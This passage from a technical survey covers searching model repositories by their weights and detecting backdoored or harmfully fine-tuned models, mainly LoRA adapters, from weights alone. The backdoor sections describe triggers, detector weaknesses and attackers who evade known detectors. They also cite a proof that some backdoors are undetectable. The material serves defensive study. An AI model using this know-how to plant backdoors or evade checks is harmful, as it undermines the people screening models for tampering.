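Over all four pictures, the query is closer to the sheep output (a distance of 1.70) than to the dog output (2.04). The dog output is farther away because of its responses to the bus and the pizza, which are irrelevant to recognising dogs. On the query's top two pictures, the distance is 0.40 to the dog output and 1.70 to the sheep output, so the search correctly returns the dog output.

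Kahana and colleagues tested text search on two collections. One contains 1,500 classifiers that they trained on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, with over 85,000 outputs in total. The other contains 71 classifiers from Hugging Face, with 400 outputs.

| Method | ImageNet, top 1 | ImageNet, top 5 | Hugging Face, top 1 | Hugging Face, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average descriptor per model | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 38.8% |
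| Outputs compared on all pictures | 16.9% | 22.8% | 22.6% | 38.6% |
| ProbeLog | 43.8% | 68.0% | 34.0% | 53.7% |

The choice of pictures matters much more for search than for predicting accuracy, where synthetic patterns worked well. With simple synthetic patterns, ProbeLog's top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet collection fell to 1.0%, and with pictures from ImageNet itself it rose to 55.4%. Everyday photographs would probably also work poorly for finding a classifier of medical scans.

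ProbeLog has to run every candidate model, although the paper's title describes a search "from weights". Probing 1,500 models with 4,000 pictures takes six million runs. To reduce this number, Kahana and colleagues ran each model on a random selection of pictures and estimated the missing responses with a method used for film recommendations, which assumes that the full table of responses has low rank. With these estimates, using 4% of 8,000 pictures per model worked as well as using 15% without them. Each model needs to be probed only once, and the stored descriptors take up 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 400 gigabytes for the collection's weights.

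A result counts as correct if the output represents the requested concept. ProbeLog does not rank dog classifiers by how well they recognise dogs, and it would need changes to handle models that generate text or images.

### WeightCLIP: searching with a dataset

A user with a new dataset may want a model that learned from similar data. Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCLIP*, train two encoders together for this purpose. The weight encoder is SANE, which cuts a network into tokens and embeds each one. The dataset encoder turns a small set of images into one vector. The contrastive loss has the same form as the one for hyper-representations, but it pairs each of a model's tokens with the vector of the model's training dataset:

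L(model→data) = −(1/BL) Σᵢ Σₜ log [ exp(s(zᵢₜ, eᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢₜ, eⱼ)) ]

Here B is the number of model–dataset pairs in the batch, L is the number of tokens per model, zᵢₜ is the embedding of token t of model i, and eᵢ is the embedding of that model's dataset. The score s is the cosine similarity divided by a constant τ.

Take a batch of two models with one token each, and let τ = 0.5. Model 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its own dataset and 0.2 to the other. Model 2 has 0.6 to its own and 0.4 to the other. Dividing by τ gives scores of 1.6 and 0.4 for model 1, and 1.2 and 0.8 for model 2, so their losses are:

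Model 1: −log [ e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.4) ] = 0.26

Model 2: −log [ e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.8) ] = 0.51

The average is 0.39. A second term, L(data→model), compares each dataset with both models. Dataset 1 has a similarity of 1.6 with its own model and 0.8 with the other, and dataset 2 has similarities of 1.2 and 0.4. Each dataset's loss is 0.37, so the second term averages 0.37 and the two terms add up to 0.76. If all four similarities were equal, the total would be 1.39. The weight encoder also keeps SANE's reconstruction loss.

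Asefaw and colleagues tested retrieval on a zoo of 10,000 checkpoints of small convolutional networks, from 100 training runs on each of 20 image datasets. Given images from one of these datasets, the search should return a model trained on it. The first result was correct for 95% of queries, compared with 10% without the contrastive loss and 90% for TANS, an earlier method that also matches datasets with models. All the reported scores are multiples of 5%, as they would be with one query per dataset, in which case the lead over TANS is a single query.

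Datasets that neither encoder has seen are a harder and more useful test. Asefaw and colleagues used six of them to search a zoo of 1,000 ResNet-18 checkpoints trained on ten other datasets. Without further training, the retrieved models averaged 26.3% accuracy on the new data, compared with about 23.5% for guessing, because a classifier trained on land use, for example, has no output for a type of blood cell. After one pass of fine-tuning, they averaged 55.6%, compared with 43.2% for models retrieved by TANS and about 44% for networks trained from scratch for one pass. A method that aligns only the dataset encoder reached 53.9%, and this 1.7-point difference is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, which was two to four points. The retrieved models are therefore useful starting points, but the evidence that aligning both encoders improves retrieval on new data is weak.

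Each WeightCLIP encoder handles one architecture, and both zoos contain only image classifiers.

### Searching past results instead of weights

A search can also rely on what people have already recorded about models. ModelLakeFishing, the system that Liu and colleagues built for their collection of three million models, uses no weights and runs no candidates. The query names a dataset, a task and a measure of success. The system works in four steps:

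1. Build a graph with a node for each model and one for each combination of dataset and task. Edges record past test results, similar datasets, and which model descends from which.
2. Train a graph neural network to give every node a vector, so that a dataset's vector is close to those of the models that did well on it. The inputs include each model's name, family and size, where known.
3. For a query, retrieve the 1,000 models with the closest vectors. An index that links nearby vectors avoids a comparison with all three million.
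4. Rerank these by combining closeness with each model's past results on the same task with other datasets, and return the top ten.

Liu and colleagues hid all results for the test datasets. The top ten included the model with the best hidden result for 29.7% of queries, averaged over three ways of dividing the data. Ranking the whole collection with the same vectors and past results gave 31.7%, so the shortcut misses the best model only slightly more often. The search takes less than a millisecond once the query has a vector.

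Past results on the same task account for much of this success. Without them, the score on one of the three divisions fell from 33.2% to 12.1%. Matching names and descriptions with a text encoder scored 4.0%, and ranking by downloads scored 0%. A ranking based only on past results would be a useful further baseline.

The score covers only models with recorded results, so the rest, which make up most of the collection, can never count as the right answer, however good they are. A query needed only three models with recorded scores to be eligible, so the "best" model may be only the best of three. The reranking also favours models with a record, which makes the system better at finding established models than overlooked ones. *ModelLens* (2026) likewise predicts rankings from leaderboard records, but it scores every query–model pair separately, which is slow for millions of models.

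### Running the candidates

A rarely downloaded model can be much better than the popular ones, as the mathematics scores in the Llama-3.1-8B family showed. Kahana and colleagues call a model a "hidden gem" if it is outside the top 1% of its family by downloads but is in the top 1% by performance and beats every model in the popular group. They found gems for every task in all four families they tested. Over 90% of the gems had no documented results for the task at which they excelled, so a search based on records would have little chance of finding them.

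Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Each of the five tasks had about 500 questions, so one family's 1.1-point gain on science questions is five or six more correct answers. The best score among several hundred models is also usually partly due to chance. The Llama family's 12.8-point gain in mathematics is 64 more correct answers, which is too many for chance to explain. However, a model could also score well because its training data included the test questions.

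Testing every model on every question takes a lot of compute, so Kahana and colleagues adapted a method called sequential halving, which gives all models a few questions, drops the worst, and gives the survivors more questions in each later round. In their version, all surviving models answer the same questions, so no model benefits from an easier set. They also keep only 100 models after the first round, because most uploaded models are clearly worse than the best. The table gives average results for the Llama family with a budget of 50 questions per model.

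| Way of choosing | Rank of chosen model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best popular version | 41.0 | 71.3% |
| Same number of questions for every model | 114.9 | 70.5% |
| Standard sequential halving | 29.9 | 72.0% |
| Modified version | 3.0 | 73.6% |
| Best model available | 1.0 | 74.7% |

The family has 617 models, so one search takes about 31,000 answers. With the same number of answers per model, searching all three million models in ModelLakeFishing's collection would take 150 million answers, and each new task would require a new set.

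### Reading weights or running models?

The scores of these five methods are not comparable, because a "correct" result means something different for each.

| Method | What it needs from each candidate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | Weights of one layer | The chosen text names the training category |
| ProbeLog | Outputs on a fixed set of pictures | The output stands for the requested concept |
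| WeightCLIP | All weights | The model learned from the query's dataset, or does well after fine-tuning |
| ModelLakeFishing | Metadata and any past results | The best model on record is in the top ten |
| Modified sequential halving | Answers to test questions | The chosen model is among the most accurate |

The case for reading weights is strongest for a large collection of untested, undocumented models from a few known families. The encoder processes each model once, and each query after that takes little compute. It can include models that ModelLakeFishing has no results for, and it needs no test questions. But the evidence so far mostly concerns what a model learned from, which is only the first of the two goals. Even W2T, whose encoder learned to predict accuracy, was scored on finding adapters for the right task, and on school mathematics it did worse than the cosine similarity of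 the raw weights. Han and colleagues describe that test as a stand-in for a full retrieval system.

Running models gives direct evidence of how well they do the user's task, and it works across architectures and families. Someone with suitable test questions and only a few hundred candidates has little reason to rely on weights instead. Kahana and colleagues think weight-space search might speed up discovery, but note that it has so far been limited to small networks and benchmarks.

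A search could also combine the two approaches, using weights to narrow millions of models to a few hundred and test questions to choose among them. The first stage would then have to keep the best models in the shortlist, which top-1 accuracy does not measure. Keeping them can be difficult. In ModelLakeFishing, the pool of 1,000 candidates contained the best recorded model for only 54% of queries on one split of the data.

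A fair comparison would give every method the same candidates and queries, and judge each by the measured accuracy of the model it returns. This requires running all the candidates in advance, as Kahana and colleagues did for their four families. The tasks, and some of the families, should be new to any trained encoder. The comparison should also count all the computation, including labelling example models and training the encoder, and show how the computation per search changes with the number of searches. Useful baselines would be the most downloaded model, a search of the documentation, raw weight distance within each family, and a random choice.

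## Can a backdoored or harmfully altered model be recognised from its weights?

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger, which could be a rare word, a fixed sentence or a style of writing. A detector that reads the weights does not need the trigger. It also suits large repositories. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that a site hosting thousands of adapters rarely has their training data, and that running them all on test inputs takes too long.

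The main alternative is trigger inversion, which searches for a change to the input that forces the model towards a particular output. A successful search produces the trigger itself, which is much stronger evidence than a suspicious score. But the search can be very slow. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known method needs more than eight days to examine an image classifier with 250 classes.

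### Learning from bad models or from normal ones

Most weight-based detectors are classifiers trained on labelled clean and backdoored models. They learn whatever features distinguish the two groups in their training set, and a new kind of backdoor may not share those features.

A true anomaly detector is trained only on clean models. It flags any model that falls outside their normal range of variation, so in principle it can catch a new kind of attack. Suppose the clean adapters for a base model have an average size (the norm of the weight difference) of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector flags any adapter more than three standard deviations from the average. It would flag an adapter of size 14, which may contain a backdoor or may only have been trained for longer, but it would miss a backdoored adapter of size 10.5.

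A classifier can therefore fail on unfamiliar attacks, and an anomaly detector on unfamiliar but harmless models. Public repositories contain plenty of the latter.

### Linear weight classification

The largest tests of backdoor detection come from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In most rounds, competitors built detectors using models labelled as clean or backdoored. The organisers then ran the detectors on models the competitors had not seen.

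Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, entered a very simple classifier. It treats each weight as a feature and has five steps:

1. If all the models are fine-tunes of one base model, subtract the base model's weights.
2. Divide each weight matrix by the standard deviation of its entries.
3. Fit a separate classifier to each matrix, and keep the 25 matrices that best distinguish held-out clean and backdoored models.
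4. Use each remaining weight on its own as a detection score and compute its AUROC. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is farthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression to these weights. It multiplies each by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant to get a total s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s).

For an example of step 4, suppose a weight is 0.1 and 0.2 in two clean models and 0.3 and 0.4 in two backdoored ones. Its AUROC is 1.0, which is as informative as possible. An AUROC of 0 would be just as useful, because the regression can give the weight a negative coefficient. If the clean values are 0.1 and 0.4 and the backdoored values are 0.2 and 0.3, the AUROC is 0.5, and the method discards the weight.

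Huster and colleagues found that, in one round of image classifiers, a classifier given the size of each weight matrix separately correctly judged whether a model was backdoored 64% of the time. The average size of the matrices was no better than guessing, so the information lies in the pattern of sizes across the network. Backdoored models do not simply have larger weights, even though they must react strongly to a small trigger.

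The linear classifier compares weights position by position, so neuron order matters. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the entries of each matrix by size when the models were trained from separate random weights. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that recognise traffic signs. But it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets fine-tuned from a common base, whose neurons already correspond.

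The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. One round had only about 23 for each of its nine combinations of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. After adding models from the released test set, Huster and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.77.

They also tested whether the detector recognises models backdoored with an unfamiliar trigger. They trained small clothing classifiers with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger, fitted the detector to one group and tested it on the other. With sorted weights, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. This is encouraging, but the two groups differed only in their trigger and shared the same architectures, dataset and training method.

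### What TrojAI concluded about weight analysis

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also describes a detector from the International Computer Science Institute. The detector computes statistics of each layer, such as the mean, norms and singular values, and passes them to a standard classifier. The table gives the AUROC of both weight-based methods and of the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues listed for each round.

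| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Weight statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
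| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

The most informative failure was in round 13, where the test models differed from the training models in both data and triggers, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. Huster and colleagues report that only one entry, which used a form of trigger inversion, scored above 0.8. The high scores in other rounds therefore depend partly on test models that resemble the training models.

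Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set is available, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. They judge trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. A large network doing a simple task has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. In one test with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. Reese and colleagues interpret this trend cautiously because the architectures differed and larger models produce more features, which require more training examples.

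More sophisticated encoders did not solve the problem. A team from SRI International built a network whose output does not depend on neuron order, similar to the equivariant encoders described earlier. On small malware detectors, reading the raw weights gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for histograms of the weights and eigenvalues. Simple statistics reached 0.99 on what appears to be the same round. Reading raw weights took so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU.

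A clean model can also be mistaken for a backdoored one. It can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans" and found that they often led to false alarms. Such a flaw may matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but it is not evidence of tampering.

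Detectors of all kinds also tended to overfit to the models of a particular round. They worked fairly well across changes in architecture and source dataset but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Weaker backdoors, which work only some of the time, could also be harder to detect. On question-answering models, they typically lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. In a later round with large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on strong backdoors, but the worst of the four was roughly at chance on a set of 12 models with weaker ones.

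### Traces in the final layer

The final layer of an image classifier is worth checking for signs of a backdoor. It gives each class i a score, zᵢ = wᵢ·f + bᵢ, where f holds the activations from the previous layer, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for that class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. If a backdoor makes the model assign every picture with the trigger to a target class t, then zₜ must be the highest score for all those pictures, whatever else they show.

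Training achieves this partly by changing wₜ and bₜ. For a picture with the trigger, the gradient of the loss with respect to wₜ is (pₜ − 1)f, where pₜ is the probability the network currently gives class t. If f = (1, 2), pₜ = 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.1 × 0.9 × (1, 2) = (0.09, 0.18) to wₜ and 0.09 to bₜ. In most networks f comes from a ReLU and has no negative entries, so these updates push the target's weights upwards.

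Fields and others used this effect in a detector for TrojAI. It adds up the final-layer weights of each class and checks for one outlying total with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. If five classes have totals of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0, the ratio is 2.9/3.1 = 0.94, which points strongly to the last class. The detector compares classes within a single model, so it can work without any other models, although a collection of labelled ones helps to set the threshold.

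Yu and colleagues found that the average weight is an unreliable indicator of a backdoor. When the trigger changes the activations only slightly, training may instead raise the bias, or change the shape of the weight distribution without making its average stand out. Their tool, DFBScanner, therefore combines several indicators. It scores how anomalous each class looks, compares the scores with those expected of a clean model, and flags the most anomalous class as the likely target.

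Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. None of the other data-free methods in the comparison detected more than about 64%. DFBScanner is close to anomaly detection, since it judges a model by its distance from a clean profile. But Yu and colleagues chose its indicators based on how well those indicators detected backdoors in various scenarios, so known attacks still shaped the detector. The method also relies on the classifier having one set of final-layer weights per class and on the backdoor favouring one or more classes, so it does not carry over directly to a language model that has learned to write a harmful paragraph.

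### Reading a whole adapter

LoRA adapters avoid some of the difficulty with large models, because an adapter contains only what the fine-tuning changed. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced PADBench, the main collection for studying backdoors in these adapters. It contains 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for several language models and a few image models. The backdoor triggers include rare words, fixed sentences, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style of writing.

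The PEFTGuard detector computes the product BA for the query and value matrices of every layer, stacks the results and passes them to a small convolutional network. Equivalent versions of an adapter have the same product, so the detector receives the same input for each. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the input is a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.

When the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters, PEFTGuard classified 98–100% of them correctly. On one dataset, it reached 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters. When it was trained on one attack and tested on another, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Its AUROC in the same tests was better, averaging 0.82 over all 12.

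The two measures can differ this much because accuracy depends on a cut-off and AUROC does not. Suppose clean adapters score between 0.01 and 0.10, and adapters with an unfamiliar backdoor score between 0.15 and 0.30. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 labels all the backdoored adapters clean. Someone screening for unknown attacks has no examples for choosing a better cut-off, so a good AUROC overstates how useful the detector would be.

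### Describing an adapter by its spectrum

A more compact approach uses the singular values of the weight difference, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its directions. The idea behind it is that a backdoor is a simple rule, linking one trigger to one response, so it may concentrate the update in a few directions. Two common measures of concentration are:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

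spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Stable rank is roughly the number of directions that matter. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the directions. Here are two updates of the same overall size, since the squares of the singular values add up to 100 in both:

| Singular values | Stable rank | Spectral entropy | Share of the largest |
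|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100/25 = 4.00 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 9, 3, 3, 1 | 100/81 = 1.23 | 1.12 | 56% |

A measure of size cannot distinguish these updates, but both measures of concentration can.

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines only the 21st layer of an adapter. For each of the layer's four attention matrices, it computes the largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the overall size of the matrix, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries. A logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a score. They trained a separate detector for each of three language models, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

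The result is clear, but it comes from a narrow benchmark. The test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, a rare word and a short phrase. The adapters also apparently changed only layer 21, so the detector examined the one layer that could contain the backdoor, whereas public adapters commonly change many layers.

Some direct evidence suggests that the leading direction can carry the backdoor. In some of the poisoned adapters, the planted response was a word beginning with "HACK". For the Llama model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 words that the update's strongest output direction favoured most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, such a word appeared at about rank 5 on average. When 1% were poisoned, it was usually missing from the list, but the detector still caught these adapters.

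No single statistic works everywhere. In one set of tests on three models, size was the weakest indicator, and the most useful statistic differed between models. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in its own collection, built on a small Qwen model. The results most likely differ because the signature depends on how the adapters were made, so it is risky to transfer a detector from one collection to another.

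### Detecting attacks that were not in the training set

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) makes this transfer its main test. In zero-shot detection, the detector must recognise a kind of backdoor or adapter that was absent from its training examples. This is closer to what repository operators face, because they don't know which attack will come next.

The Z-PEFT detector computes a separate spectrum for every attention head. It multiplies the rows of B that belong to one head by A and finds the singular values of the result, using the same shortcut through small matrices as the W2T encoder. It then records the eight largest values and eight summary measures, including stable rank and spectral entropy. Repeating this for the query update, the value update and their sum in every head of Llama-2-7B gives 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. The final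 step is again a logistic regression.

Separate spectra should help if a backdoor affects only a few heads, since a summary of the whole matrix could hide the change. Pitzalis and colleagues tested the method on PADBench adapters trained to sort news articles. They trained each detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the AUROC.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Single-layer detector |
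|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Z-PEFT did best on every attack, but Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had made almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues had already tried a stronger version of PEFTGuard on the same four attacks. They trained with a contrastive loss, which draws adapters with the same label together, and averaged the weights of three detectors. On the attack left out of training, this version scored between 0.92 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.96. The two studies may have divided the adapters differently, so these scores are not directly comparable with Z-PEFT's 0.94. They suggest, though, that detectors trained on raw weights can generalise about as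 well as those trained on spectra if the training is good enough. Z-PEFT has a clearer advantage in training time, since it needed only 31 minutes, most of it for computing the spectra.

The single-layer detector did poorly even when it had trained on the same attack, scoring only 0.45 on rare words, 0.41 on sentence structure and 0.64 on writing style. It therefore seems unsuited to these adapters, rather than mainly failing to generalise, perhaps because layer 21 holds only a small part of the change. Pitzalis and colleagues describe it as using five features instead of 20, so they apparently tested an earlier version. Even so, it scored 1.00 on its authors' benchmark and 0.47 on another, which shows that a perfect score on one collection may not carry over to others.

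Z-PEFT can also fail on an attack missing from its training set. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a broader mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types, leaving out one combination at a time. When they left out an attack that uses a single odd word to trigger toxic answers, the AUROC was only 0.64, although the mixture included another attack that produces toxic answers. The overall AUROC was 0.999 on attacks and adapter types in the training set.

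The detector's AUROC was at least 0.99 on most unseen adapter types (standard LoRA and three close variants), but only 0.26 on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each update during training. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard, trained on LoRA, scored 0.00 on AdaLoRA. Both detectors picked up a difference between clean and backdoored AdaLoRA adapters, but scored it in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would help, but a user would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that they should be reversed. Both detectors worked almost perfectly when such adapters were included in the training set.

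### Harmful training without a trigger

A developer can also make a model more harmful in general, without a trigger. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a three-billion-weight version of Llama. Ten were healthy and came from ordinary training on good answers. Fourteen came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Most of the rest came from activation steering, which Paul used to construct adapters without gradient training.

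A logistic regression separated every pair of categories perfectly (AUROC 1.0), using each layer's spectrum and how far the layer's leading directions differed from those of healthy adapters. However, the test sets had only two to five adapters per category. With three adapters in one category and two in the other, random scores would produce an AUROC of 1.0 one time in ten.

The design also makes the task easier than it sounds. All the healthy adapters came from one training method and the fourteen harmful or unhelpful ones from another, so a classifier could separate them by recognising the method. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem, because both used DPO with identical settings. But the adapters within each group apparently shared a random seed and 200 training examples, and differed mainly in how long they were trained. Splitting them between the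 classifier's training and test sets is much like splitting the checkpoints of a single run. Testing on adapters trained with new seeds and examples would better show whether a classifier can recognise the objective itself from the weights.

The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a different method. After training on healthy and DPO adapters, it ranked every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. This result is also confounded because the steered adapters made the model produce incoherent text. The failure might reflect that damage and provide little evidence about working harmful adapters made by other methods.

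Paul also tested the models on 330 harmful requests. Models with the harm-preferring adapters complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for those with healthy adapters. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. Most of this correlation came from the difference between the healthy group and the others, because scores were close to 0 for healthy adapters and close to 1 for the rest. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 1, but complied with only 15.3% of the requests. The score therefore indicates unusual training, but is a poor guide to how harmful an adapter is.

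### When backdoors are rare

Nearly all these tests use collections in which a large share of the models are bad. In a real repository, bad models are probably much rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
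| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 4.5% of the flagged adapters are poisoned. For half of them to be, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Current benchmarks are too small to show that a detector achieves this. The single-layer detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters for each model, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would also raise none in one such test out of twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters, as varied as those in the repository, with no false alarms.

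The detector in the example is still useful as a first stage, because it reduces the adapters that need slower examination from 100,000 to 2,093 and keeps 95 of the 100 poisoned ones among them. The TrojAI report likewise suggests screening by weights and then confirming suspicious cases by trigger inversion. Removing flagged adapters automatically would be much harder to justify, because it would remove about 21 harmless adapters for every poisoned one.

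### Adversaries who know about the detector

The scores so far come mostly from tests against attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers won't try, and Pitzalis and colleagues leave informed attackers to future work. Sun and colleagues are among the few to have tested informed attackers. Their detector withstood random changes to the weights, but an attacker who could train a copy of it sometimes escaped detection. Evading it completely weakened the backdoor substantially, while partial evasion did less damage. A published detector may therefore be less reliable in use than on its benchmark, because attackers can study it.

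Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are computationally undetectable, meaning that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. For certain kinds of network, this holds even with full access to the weights. The experiments show that many ordinary backdoors leave clear traces, and the proof does not mean that the backdoors in today's repositories are undetectable. But no practical scan of the weights can guarantee that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

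## Can weights be read to say what a model has learned?

A classifier can only choose among answers listed in advance, such as "clean" and "backdoored". An auditor with an unfamiliar fine-tune would often prefer a description of what the model has learned. Methods that try to provide this can support three kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse. Decoding a property from the weights shows only that they contain information about it. A description is a statement about the model's behaviour, which we can check by running the model. An explanation identifies which parts of the network produce that behaviour, and how.

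If a developer briefly trains an adapter on basketball reports, someone might correctly decode the topic from the weights even if the model never brings up basketball. It would then be false to say that the model brings up basketball. Even a true description of the model's behavior would not identify which weights are responsible for it.

### The strongest directions of a weight difference

The decomposition behind the canonical form of LoRA adapters can help show what an adapter has learned. The leading input directions show which inputs the adapter responds to most, and the output directions show what it adds to the model's internal state. In the earlier example, ΔW = [[12, 9], [16, 12]] maps its input direction (0.8, 0.6) to (15, 20), which is 25 times its output direction (0.6, 0.8), and maps the perpendicular input (0.6, −0.8) to zero. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters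 for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) builds on this property.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use output directions to monitor a fine-tuned language model while it runs. Their method, WeightWatch, has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the model's internal state, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block.
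2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of them.
3. Run the model on ordinary prompts, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The method needs no examples of the trigger, and its false-alarm rate is bounded. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, the rate is below 1% after 256,000 prompts.

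Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of conversations with a trigger and 0.2–0.7% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of conversations with a trigger. The trigger words there included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary prompts and had probably widened the normal ranges. Detection was much better with other trigger words. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, WeightWatch caught 98.7–100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate under 2%. BEAT, a method that uses only the model's outputs, caught 0.3–32% at a 2% false-alarm rate.

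WeightWatch was also tested on models whose developers had tried to erase their knowledge of a topic. It flagged 95% and 91% of questions about that topic for two models, but only 36% for a third. The most useful direction in a weight matrix is not always the strongest. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

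To find out what the directions mean, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and GPT-5.1 summarised the common pattern in at most ten words. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, two for Llama 3.1 8B and one for OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but the summary counts did not reflect the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

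OLMo's training data is public, so the directions could also be checked against it. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of the sampled examples but matched no direction. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour much. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to test, because a missing direction could mean either that the model learned little from the data or that the method missed what it learned. The method also cannot describe a behaviour that none of the million conversations triggers.

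One shortcut is to translate a direction into words by comparing it with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this with adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words came top of the list for some layer, direction and sign. But a suggestive word is poor evidence about any particular adapter when there are so many lists to search. Even with one direction per matrix, 28 layers, two matrices per layer and two signs give 112 lists. The "HACK" test in the previous section was more convincing because it looked for one known word in one layer.

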